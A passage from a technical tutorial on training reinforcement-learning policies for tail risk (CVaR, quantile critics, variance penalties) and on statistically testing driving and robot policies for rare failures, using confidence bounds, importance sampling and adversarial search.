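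Muni and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. They divided the running threshold into 5,000 levels. Each observed move can be used to update all of them, because the reward determines how each level changes. For small α, the trained robots had a better CVaR than a robot trained to maximize its average return, and they entered fewer craters as α fell. Learning from experience gave nearly the same results as an exact calculation, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

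The method has not yet been shown to work with neural networks and continuous states. Its guarantee also weakens as the tail fraction α shrinks, because the largest possible error is γ/(1 − γ) times the spacing of the levels, divided by α. At γ = 0.99 and α = 5%, that is 1,980 times the spacing, although the actual error may be far smaller.

Another popular approach tracks a tail size instead of a target and gives each possible next state its own share of the tail. According to Muni and colleagues, Hau and others showed in 2023 that this decomposition optimises the wrong objective and does not recover the best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* reached the same conclusion in 2025. Engineers who reuse older CVaR code should therefore check whether it tracks a target or a tail size.

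### Learning from the worst episodes

Policy gradient methods can avoid step-by-step values altogether and adjust the network from complete episodes. For CVaR, the usual procedure is:

1. Run a batch of N episodes with the current policy.
2. Find q, the α-quantile of their returns.
3. Give each episode with a return G at or below q the weight G − q, and give every other episode a weight of zero.
4. Change the network so that the actions in the weighted episodes become less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

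With a 5% tail and 100 episodes, 95 contribute nothing. To base one update on 100 tail episodes, the engineer has to run 2,000.

In the driving example, even the tail may contribute nothing. About 37% of Medium's batches of 100 trips contain no crash, so every trip returns 8 and every weight is zero. In about 56% of Fast's batches, at least five trips crash, which makes q equal to −40. Each crash then has a weight of −40 − (−40) = 0, so the car that most needs to improve learns nothing from those batches. Real crashes differ in severity, so the weights would rarely all be exactly zero, but a tail of nearly equal returns still gives a very weak signal.

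Another weakness is called "blindness to success". Suppose a car that usually rushes through a blind junction slows down on one trip and gets through safely. Because that trip is among the good ones, the algorithm gives it zero weight. The algorithm can make rushing less likely after a crash, but it can't learn directly from the safe trip. Although making good trips better doesn't improve CVaR, those trips also contain information about how to avoid bad ones.

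Luo and Delage (2026) review several remedies in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. One is to practise dangerous scenarios more often, which requires control over the simulator's randomness. Another, return capping, replaces every return above the target with the target and spreads the capped return over the steps. Without discounting, this gives the same reward per step as the formula from Muni and colleagues. But return capping needs the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, which is rarely known before training.

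Luo and Delage's method combines the tail gradient with a quantile gradient. CVaR at level α is the average of all quantiles from 0 to α, so both gradients optimize the same objective. Unlike CVaR, a single quantile has a valid step-by-step rule, so the quantile gradient can be computed using every episode.

For each episode, the program draws a quantile level between 0 and α and updates it after each step. Suppose the 5% quantile of the return from the starting state is 6, and the first step earns 1. The agent must earn 5 more to reach 6. If 5 is the 20% quantile of the return from the new state, the program continues at the 20% level. The level rises when an episode goes badly because a larger share of the possible futures now falls in the tail.

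At the 5% level, the simplest form of the rule gives an action a credit of 0.05 if its outcome beats the predicted quantile and −0.95 if it falls short. Good outcomes now count too, though much less than bad ones.

Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with ten seeds each and only 20 episodes per update:

- In a maze, every step costs 1 point and the goal earns 10. The short route crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. With α = 10%, the plain tail gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, and return capping missed the safer, longer route in some seeds. The combined method quickly settled on it.
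- In a moon-landing game, landing on the right adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. At α = 20%, only the combined method came close to always landing on the left.
- When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent earns 1 point per step, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10 if the cart is too far right. The plain tail gradient avoided the noisy area but learned slowly. Return capping earned high returns without reliably avoiding it. The combined method managed both.

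These results support the claim that the method needs fewer episodes, but they are weaker evidence about rare accidents. The noise in these tasks is large and frequent, so a batch of 20 episodes usually contains some bad outcomes, whereas Medium crashes in only about 18% of batches that size. Luo and Delage do not settle whether the quantile updates always converge, and they suggest fading them out during training so that the plain tail gradient determines the final policy.

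### Predicting quantiles instead of averages

A critic is a network that predicts future return or cost for a given state and action. An ordinary critic predicts the average. A quantile critic predicts a set of quantiles, from which the program can calculate CVaR. For a safety cost, where high is bad, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a recorded step: a state, an action, its cost and the next state.
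2. Add the cost to the discounted quantiles that the critic predicts for the next state. The results are the targets.
3. Move each predicted quantile towards the targets, with unequal force. For the 95% quantile, an error counts 19 times as much if the prediction was too low as if it was too high. The prediction settles where about 95% of outcomes lie below it.
4. Average the highest quantiles to estimate the CVaR of the cost, and use this estimate in place of the average cost when updating the policy and its Lagrange multiplier.

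The method can learn from every step, including steps collected with earlier versions of the policy, so it uses data far more efficiently than the plain tail gradient.

The critic can still miss very rare events. Enwerem and colleagues describe the common choice of evenly spaced quantile levels. With 20 levels, the highest is 97.5%. Medium crashes on 1% of trips, so its 97.5% quantile for collisions is zero, and the critic would estimate a CVaR of zero at the 5% level when the correct value is 0.2. With 100 levels, one of the top five quantiles would be 1 and their average would be 0.2, provided the network had trained on enough crashes to learn that quantile.

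Several methods with quantile critics also learn a policy that is best for neither static nor nested risk, according to a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that Muni and colleagues cite. Choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state ignores the rewards and penalties so far in the episode, as the agent did when it abandoned its plan in Gagne and Dayan's example. Bäuerle and Ott's running target supplies this information.

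Enwerem and colleagues use a single network for both purposes. They add a penalty for the CVaR of safety violations to the loss that trains the quantiles, and estimate that CVaR from a smoothed distribution of recorded costs. They report that a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles arrives more often and collides less often than with risk-neutral methods.

### Why risk-averse agents explore too little

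An agent learns how bad a route can be by driving it. If a risk-averse agent initially overestimates how bad the worst case is, it avoids the route and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. McCarthy and colleagues found this in the two-route maze from the previous section, where some agents took neither the short route nor the long one.

The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The average cost over the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable.

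The researchers' remedy, ORAC, uses a separate exploration policy to collect data. ORAC trains several critics from different starting weights and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement suggests that the agent has little experience with an action. The exploration policy uses optimistic estimates, made by adding a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracting a multiple of it from each predicted quantile of the cost. It shifts each action slightly in the direction that looks best under these estimates. The shift shrinks to zero by the end of training, and the final policy doesn't use the optimistic estimates.

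| Chance of a guard | Method | Seeds that found the long route | Average training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Risk-averse baseline | 6 of 10 | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 10 of 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | Risk-averse baseline | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

The averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. With only ten seeds, either difference alone could be due to chance, but the combined difference of 18 successes out of 20 against 9 out of 20 probably isn't. The maze contained a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long route, and the baseline often failed even with this help.

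In larger tasks the gains were small. On a robot task with static obstacles, ORAC earned 34.2 points against the baseline's 33.8 when both limited the CVaR of the worse half of episodes, and the spreads between seeds overlapped. On a harder task with moving obstacles, both methods exceeded their limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, with ORAC at 12.7 and the baseline at 11.4. ORAC does not make exploration safe, so it is better suited to training in a simulator than on a public road.

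McCarthy and colleagues included an agent with an ordinary limit on average cost. In the two robot tasks, its average costs were 15.5 and 19.7, well above the limit of 10. Because the agent didn't meet its limit, its bad tails are weak evidence about the effect of average limits.

### Penalising variance during training

To train with a variance penalty, the program estimates the variance of the return after each action and subtracts β times that variance from the predicted return. The program can learn from every step, but the variance is harder to estimate than the average return because it depends on the squared return. Many methods train a second critic to estimate the variance, and errors in that critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

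Panda and colleagues replace the second critic with one of two estimates that need less computation. One measures how much the value predictions have fluctuated during training. The other keeps ten copies of the value table, each of which learns from a random half of the steps, and measures how much their predictions differ. Both measure variation in the predictions, which can differ from variation in the returns. After enough training, the ten copies could all predict that a Fast trip is worth 7.5 on average, and the penalty would nearly vanish even though one trip in 20 still ended in a crash. The convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that the variance estimate stay below a fixed limit, not that it be accurate.

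In tests, the estimates steered agents away from noise. On a 12-by-12 grid with a zone of random rewards, using the fluctuation estimate reduced the variance of returns from about 3,000 to 500 with little change in the average. This is an easy case because the random rewards average zero and a detour lowers the return only slightly.

In the superconducting-wire study, Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 factory measurements and added noise that increases near the limits of the heater settings. At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell from 6.78 to 2.52, and the average current the wire could carry fell by 6.3%. Even here, reducing the spread was a different goal from improving the tail. At β = 1, the standard deviation rose to 4.16, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 53.43, better than the 52.55 at β = 0.01.

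### A robot in a crowd

Risk measures can also constrain single movements. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a space 12 metres square with 20 moving obstacles. The policy outputs a speed and a turn, along with a risk level and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. A safety layer then changes the proposed movement as little as possible to satisfy a CVaR condition on the clearance to the three nearest obstacles. The robot trains with this layer in place, so the policy learns to work with it.

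The researchers tested each version in 500 episodes and reported collisions as well as returns:

| Version | Average return | Collision rate | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.21 | 2.6% | 14.4 s |
| Fixed risk level and margin | 2.89 | 14.4% | 12.8 s |
| No safety layer | 3.31 | 19.6% | 6.4 s |

The robot without a safety layer has the highest return, although it collides more than seven times as often as the full method. It is also more than twice as fast, which raises its return because later rewards are discounted. In another comparison in the paper, the full method has the same collision rate but a return of only 2.38, so the returns are comparable only within the table.

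The safety result depends on the simulator giving the safety layer the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate. The formal guarantee also does not establish the low collision rate measured in the experiment. At the settings used, it allows so much risk per step that the guaranteed chance of avoiding all collisions over a trip of several seconds is practically zero.

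### When to train for the tail

None of these methods is necessary for the five cars, because CVaR at the 5% level ranks them in the same order as a collision penalty of 1,000. An engineer can train with that penalty and a standard algorithm, which learns about progress from every trip instead of wasting the ordinary ones. Crashes remain just as rare in the data. A limit on the collision rate also works.

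A stricter average limit can sometimes replace a tail limit even when costs vary. If costs are never negative, the average over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 20 times the overall average. Keeping the overall average below one twentieth of the tail limit therefore always satisfies the tail limit, but is often far too strict. In the maze, the average cost would have to be below 0.25, which neither route can achieve.

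The maze also shows when a limit on average cost cannot keep the agent off the short route. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, so a limit of 4 forces the agent onto the long route. With a 10% chance, the short route averages only 3.8, so any average limit that allows the long route also allows the short one, which earns more. In that case, the engineer needs a tail limit or a separate limit on how often the cost reaches 20.

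That second option is simpler if someone can name the dangerous event in advance. Tail training is more useful when severity varies widely, or when bad episodes have too many causes to list. It also requires enough bad episodes to learn from, which usually means using a simulator. It is sensible to train with a stricter average limit first, then measure the resulting policy's worst outcomes. If they are still unacceptable, that policy is a better starting point for tail training than a random one, whose worst episodes may all look alike.

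## Testing a trained policy for rare failures

Measuring a policy's worst outcomes takes far more episodes than measuring its average return, because most episodes contain no failure. The training log is a poor substitute for a test because the policy kept changing during training and may have taken random actions that it will never take in use. To find out how often Medium crashes, an engineer has to stop training, keep one version of the network and run it for new episodes.

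### The test procedure

1. Freeze the policy. Save the network, and decide whether it always takes its preferred action or draws actions at random. It should do the same in the test as in use.
2. Write down the conditions: the routes, traffic and weather, and how common each of them is.
3. Fix the limits and the number of episodes before seeing any results. The fleet owner might ask for 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 2%. Define a collision, and decide what to do with episodes that the simulator aborts.
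4. Run fresh episodes, with random seeds that played no part in training or in choosing this version of the network.
5. For each episode, store the seed, the undiscounted total of every reward term, every collision with its severity, and the reason the episode ended.
6. Compute the averages, event rates and tails, each with an interval, and compare them with the limits.

Suppose an engineer saves ten versions of a car during training, all exactly as safe as Medium, and tests each on 100 trips. There is a 99% chance that at least one version finishes without a collision. If the engineer releases that version, its clean record is worthless as evidence of safety, because the engineer chose the version for that record. Repeating a failed test until the car passes has the same effect, since Medium needs fewer than three attempts on average to complete 100 trips without a collision.

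The episodes should also be independent. If a car always succeeds or always fails on a given route, the engineer learns much less from ten trips on each of ten routes than from one trip on each of 100 routes.

### How many episodes a test needs

A car that crashes on a share p of its trips completes n trips without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the collision rate after a clean test:

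p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 trips without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 2.95% per trip. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 100 trips without a collision.

| Trips without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate | Chance that Medium manages this | Chance that Cautious manages this |
|---|---|---|---|
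| 100 | 2.95% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Practically zero | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision from Cautious, the engineer needs about 3,000 trips.

A test that allows no collisions often fails cars whose collision rate is well below the limit. For a limit of 2%, such a test needs 149 trips, and Medium, whose true rate is 1%, passes only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some collisions. Medium passes 79% of the time with 1,000 trips and at most 12 collisions, and 98% of the time with 2,000 trips and at most 29 collisions. In all three tests, a car that crashes on exactly 2% of its trips has at most a 5% chance of passing.

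### Intervals for a rate and for a tail

When a test does contain collisions, the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the measured rate works badly. For one collision in 100 trips it runs from about −1% to 3%, and for no collisions it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both faults:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. One collision in 100 trips gives an interval from 0.2% to 5.4%, which includes the true rates of both Medium and Fast. Ten collisions in 1,000 trips give 0.5% to 1.8%.

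Estimating CVaR takes even more data because the estimate uses only the worst episodes in the test. The worst 5% of 100 episodes is five episodes, and the worst 1% is a single one. At c = 50, Medium's true CVaR at the 1% level is −42. A test of 100 trips has no collisions 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of 8. Otherwise the estimate is −42. The average estimate is about −24, which is too optimistic. Small samples generally bias the estimate in this direction, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes the highest value over all targets b, and choosing the best target for the sample tends to overstate the policy's CVaR.

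For a large test, an approximate standard error of CVaR is

SD((q − G)⁺) / (α√n)

where SD is the standard deviation across episodes and q is the α-quantile of the returns. For Medium at the 5% level, it is 9.9 after 100 trips, 3.1 after 1,000 and 1.0 after 10,000. Since the CVaR itself is −2, a test of 100 trips is of little use. With ten collisions in 1,000 trips, this formula gives a 95% interval from −8.2 to 4.2.

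In the driving example, the engineer can get a better interval for CVaR by converting the Wilson interval for the collision rate, p. Medium's CVaR at the 5% level is 8 − 1,000p when p is at most 5%, so the converted interval is −10.3 to 2.6. It extends further below the estimate than above it. This is appropriate because a short test is more likely to underestimate the collision rate than to overestimate it.

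When severity varies, there is no such shortcut, and many engineers use the bootstrap. It draws n episodes at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculates their CVaR. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. But the bootstrap can only reuse failures that occurred. After 100 clean trips, every redrawn sample is also clean, so the interval runs from 8 to 8, even though the upper bound of 2.95% on the collision rate allows a CVaR as low as −21.5.

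### How far a real car has to drive

On real roads, people usually count failures per mile. The same calculation then gives the distance a car has to cover without a failure:

distance = −ln(1 − C) / λ

where C is the confidence and λ is the highest acceptable number of failures per mile. At 95% confidence this is about 3/λ. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) works through an example with a human baseline of 1.42 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, which is close to the American rate of road deaths, and a target of half that. The formula gives 422 million miles, and a safety factor of 2 doubles this to 844 million.

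More frequent events need much less driving to test. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One million miles without a crash would be enough to show that an autonomous car crashes less often than they do.

Waymo's driverless taxis provide data on this scale. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and others. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below. It took 56.7 million miles to break the comparison down into eleven types of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that,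 over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's insurance claims for injury were 92% below those of the overall driving population and 90% below those for recent cars with driver assistance.

The same paper puts Waymo's total at 200 million miles by February 2026. At the baseline of 1.42 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, a human driver would average 2.8 failures over that distance and have a 6% chance of none. Even a record of no failures would therefore fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that a car beats this baseline. Such totals also fit poorly with the first step of the test procedure, because an operator that updates its software along the way is adding up miles from several policies.

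### Policies within budget on average but not in the tail

Tests of research policies are much shorter. In the October preprint *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and measured their worst outcomes as well as their averages. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a separate safety cost. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and the cost of each step is the number of safety rules the robot is breaking. In the locomotion tasks, a robot runs under a speed limit, and each step above the limit costs 1. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25 per episode.

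Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the ten highest-cost episodes of its 100 have an average cost of at most 25. If 90 episodes have zero cost and ten have a cost of 100 each, the overall average is 10, well within budget, but the policy is not tail-safe because the ten worst episodes average 100.

They tested five standard algorithms that limit the average cost. The table shows each algorithm's results on PointGoal1, a navigation task, averaged over three training runs (four for PPO-Lagrangian). "Lagrangian" marks the algorithms that adjust a multiplier during training.

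| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only algorithm whose average cost, 19, is within budget. The worst tenth of its episodes accounts for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other nine tenths have an average cost under 6. An engineer who looked only at the overall average would accept a policy whose worst episodes have costs more than five times the budget.

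The three algorithms with high returns have average costs about twice the budget, so an ordinary test would be enough to rule them out. For SAC-Lagrangian, even the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs average about 40. On two harder navigation tasks, tail costs ranged from 246 to 455, and returns were at most 11.1. The preprint's title therefore describes CPO, which barely does the task, better than it describes the other four algorithms.

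Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint:

- Feasibility gating. A critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In one version, the policy pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can, and otherwise only tries to stay safe.
- The remaining budget as part of the state. The robot observes what fraction of its budget is left, and once it has overspent, a penalty replaces its reward.
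- A multiplier that responds to the tail. The program raises the penalty according to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or according to their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile critic, which estimates the tail of the future cost for each state and action.

None of these methods worked on PointGoal1. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The methods based on the multiplier and the quantile critic also failed on PointButton1, with tail costs between 200 and 420. Unlike the car Parked, which is perfectly safe, these robots gave up almost all their reward and still broke the rules. In the worst navigation episodes, the cost built up over long stretches rather than in one accident.

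Tetteh and Fleming adapted McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC method into OQ-SAC and trained it on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks to compare the two kinds of task.

| Task | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
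| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 88 | 468 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. On Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3. OQ-SAC's special features probably don't explain its tail safety. Versions without its optimistic exploration, or with an average in place of the tail estimate, were also tail-safe on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on both of those tasks too, in a single run each, when it trained with a stricter average budget of 5 or 10.

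Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of 200 further episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The share of safe episodes is not enough to judge the tail, though. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, yet the worst 10% had an average cost of 116.

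It is unclear whether the type of task explains the difference. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, but the two groups also differ in how the cost arises. A runner can always slow down, whereas a hazard may lie between a robot and its goal. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of how the cost arises, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. But they trained only one policy per setting, none was tail-safe, and the result with two hazards did not fit this pattern.

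Most of the other results come from three training runs, and the 38 runs that tested tighter constraints had one seed per configuration. The test policies always took the same action in the same state, so the results may not apply to a policy that samples its actions in use. Tetteh and Fleming give the spread between training runs but no interval for a single policy's tail cost. The missing interval hardly matters for the navigation failures, because their tail costs are several times the budget.

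It matters more for the successes. Even if a test of 100 episodes records no cost, up to 3% of the policy's episodes could still be bad. If the robot broke the speed limit at every step of those episodes, the average cost of the worst tenth of all episodes would be almost 300. Nothing suggests that the HalfCheetah policies behave like this, but 100 episodes cannot rule it out.

### Making failures more common in the test

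For a car like Cautious, running more ordinary trips soon becomes wasteful. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, had a simulated four-legged robot that failed at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 2,800 attempts. Importance sampling gets more information from each run. The test program picks dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then gives each result a weight to correct for this. If P(s) is the real probability of a situation s and q(s) its probability in the test, then

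failure rate = average over the test of w(s) × f(s), with w(s) = P(s)/q(s)

where f(s) is 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose another driver runs a red light on one trip in 500, and Cautious crashes on half of those trips and on no others, which gives its usual collision rate of 0.1%. The engineer has another driver run the light on half of the test trips. Each of these trips gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and each of the other trips gets 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. In 1,000 test trips there are about 250 crashes, so the estimate is 250 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.0055 percentage points. An ordinary test would need about 333,000 trips to be as precise.

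The test can miss a kind of failure that the engineer did not expect. Suppose Cautious also crashes on one ordinary trip in 5,000, so that its true collision rate is 0.12%. The 500 ordinary trips in the test have a 90% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the engineer reports 0.1% with a small standard error. If one does occur, its weight of 1.996 triples the estimate to 0.3%. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns more generally that the method can fail when the test distribution does not cover the real one well.

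A partial safeguard is to draw a share ε of the test situations from the real distribution P and the rest according to predicted risk, so that no importance weight can exceed 1/ε. He and colleagues use this kind of mixture, with a small network that predicts which situations the robot will fail in.

Engineers should also report the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the test. He and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm that picks up a banana and puts it down elsewhere. The method's estimated failure rate was 3.7%, against 8.5% for a comparison method. Each figure came from 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of 12.4. One failure in 12 equally weighted trials would be a rate of 8%, so the difference of less than 5 percentage points is weak evidence that their method fails less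 often, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driverless cars. They built a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and filled it with traffic modelled on human driving. To check the model, they compared its crash rate of 2.93 per million miles with the rate of 3.00 from police records. They then made dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more frequent and weighted the results to correct for this. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

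Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated driving would also have revealed the problem quickly. The method is more useful for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver. The measured crash rate also depends on the simulation. *TeraSim* (2025) reports an earlier test of the same program, with 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the rate it gives for human drivers, 1.86 per million. Changes in the software, the route or the traffic model could explain the difference between the two tests. In both, the simulator gave the program the exact position of every other car, so neither estimate includes crashes caused by poor vision.

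### Searching for failures

If the engineer wants to find and repair faults rather than measure a rate, no weights are necessary. An adversarial search goes as follows:

1. List what the test program may vary, such as the speed of another car and the moment it pulls out.
2. Choose a score for how close a run came to disaster, such as the smallest distance between the cars.
3. Let an optimiser, or a second reinforcement-learning agent, change the situation to make the score worse.
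4. Save every failure, replay it, and check whether it could happen on a real road.

Liu and colleagues found several faults in Autoware when they let the surrounding traffic challenge the car. In one case, another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a list of standard scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed this fault. Autoware also did not give up its right of way when aggressive drivers merged into its path, which led to several crashes.

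It is easy to mistake the share of failures found in a search for the failure rate in real use. In a separate part of their study, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, with extra cases in the most difficult range. Autoware failed eight of the skills and collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Most such encounters on a real street are easier than the test cases.

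A search that finds no failures proves little either. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover a limited portion of the possible failures. Passing a few hard cases also proves little. A Tesla passed all ten of the cases that Liu and colleagues staged on the real test track, but even if those ten were a random sample of similar cases, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. The researchers present the track test as a demonstration of the method. If the engineer trains the policy on the failures from a search, the next test needs new cases.

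### Estimating risk from logged data

Sometimes an engineer has records from an old policy and wants to know how risky a new one would be before running it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, do this for tasks with a single decision:

1. Give each recorded episode a weight, the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one.
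2. Estimate the return distribution of the new policy. The estimated probability of a return at or below z is the sum of the weights of all episodes with such returns, divided by the number of episodes.
3. Calculate the average, the CVaR and any other risk measure from that distribution.

For example, an old policy hurried through a junction on 100 of 1,000 trips and crashed on 4 of them. It drove calmly on the other 900 and crashed on 2. A new policy would hurry half the time, so the hurried trips get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the calm trips 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The new policy's estimated collision rate is (4 × 5 + 2 × 0.56)/1,000, or 2.1%, compared with 0.6% in the log.

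Huang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for many risk measures at once, so the engineer can calculate several from the same estimate. But a small tail magnifies the error. If returns span a range D and the tail fraction is α, an error in the estimated probabilities can change CVaR by up to D/α times that error. With a range of 50 and a 5% tail, an error of one percentage point can change CVaR by up to 10.

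Driving involves many decisions, so the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the method to this case, with error limits that depend on the size of the weights. If the new policy is only 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 200-step trip has a weight of about 190 million, and a few trips determine the whole estimate.

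If the old policy never hurried, even a very long log has no data on hurrying. The engineer also needs the probability of each recorded action, which recordings of human drivers do not include. For long trips and rare crashes, logged data is therefore more useful for ruling out an obviously dangerous policy than for confirming that a policy is safe.

### When the conditions change

All these intervals apply only to the test conditions, which may differ from the conditions in use. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by letting one network control every car in the simulator. The policy had almost no at-fault collisions when it drove among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high in traffic that followed a simple rule for keeping its distance. More training did not steadily reduce this higher rate, even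 after 100 billion steps. A million test episodes among copies of the policy could therefore produce a very narrow interval around a collision rate that is far too low for other traffic.

The score also depends on which scenarios are used. A rule-based planner in the same study scored 64 out of 100 on randomly chosen scenarios and 24 on scenarios chosen for heavy interaction with other traffic.

Smaller changes can have a clear effect too. Wang and colleagues trained a robot with a safety layer to cross a crowd. It collided in 2.6% of episodes with 20 obstacles, the number used in training, and in 7.8% with 30. For a policy without the safety layer, the rate rose from 41.8% to 57.6%. When the obstacles were made larger instead, the robot with the safety layer collided in 3.2% of episodes. With 500 episodes, the difference from 2.6% could be due to chance.

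An engineer who knows which conditions will vary can test each one separately and weight the failure rates by how common the conditions are. For example, the car that crashes on 0.5% of dry trips and 6.5% of wet ones would show a rate of 0.5% if tested only on dry roads, but its overall rate is 2% if a quarter of trips are wet. The engineer can calculate without another test that the rate would be 3.5% in a rainier city where half of trips are wet, provided that wet roads there are no more dangerous than the ones in the test. The engineer would have to run new trips to measure the crash rate in snow.

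## Comparing policies and reporting the result

Once the tests are done, the engineer has to pick a car. A single score is a poor guide, since Fast and Medium tie on average return at c = 50 and each of the five cars comes first or ties for first under some measure. It is safer to apply the requirements in a fixed order:

1. Remove every policy whose upper confidence bound exceeds a hard limit, such as a ceiling on the collision rate.
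2. Discard any policy that another one dominates on task performance, event rate and tail.
3. Choose among the rest by a preference stated before the test.

Suppose each car makes 3,000 fresh trips, and the results happen to match the true rates: 150 collisions for Fast, 90 for Brisk, 30 for Medium, 3 for Cautious and none for Parked. Testing five cars raises the chance that a dangerous one will pass by luck. The engineer therefore uses a one-sided 99% bound for each car, which keeps the chance of approving any car whose true collision rate is over the limit to at most 5%.

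| Policy | Upper bound on the collision rate | 2% ceiling | 0.5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.0% | Fails | Fails |
| Brisk | 3.8% | Fails | Fails |
| Medium | 1.5% | Passes | Fails |
| Cautious | 0.33% | Passes | Passes |
| Parked | 0.15% | Passes | Passes |

Under the 2% ceiling, Medium, Cautious and Parked remain, and none of them dominates another. An owner who wants as much progress as possible would choose Medium. Under a 0.5% ceiling, the same owner would choose Cautious, which makes 2 units less progress per trip than Medium. Under a 0.1% ceiling, every car fails, even Parked, because 3,000 trips without a collision are too few to establish a rate that low.

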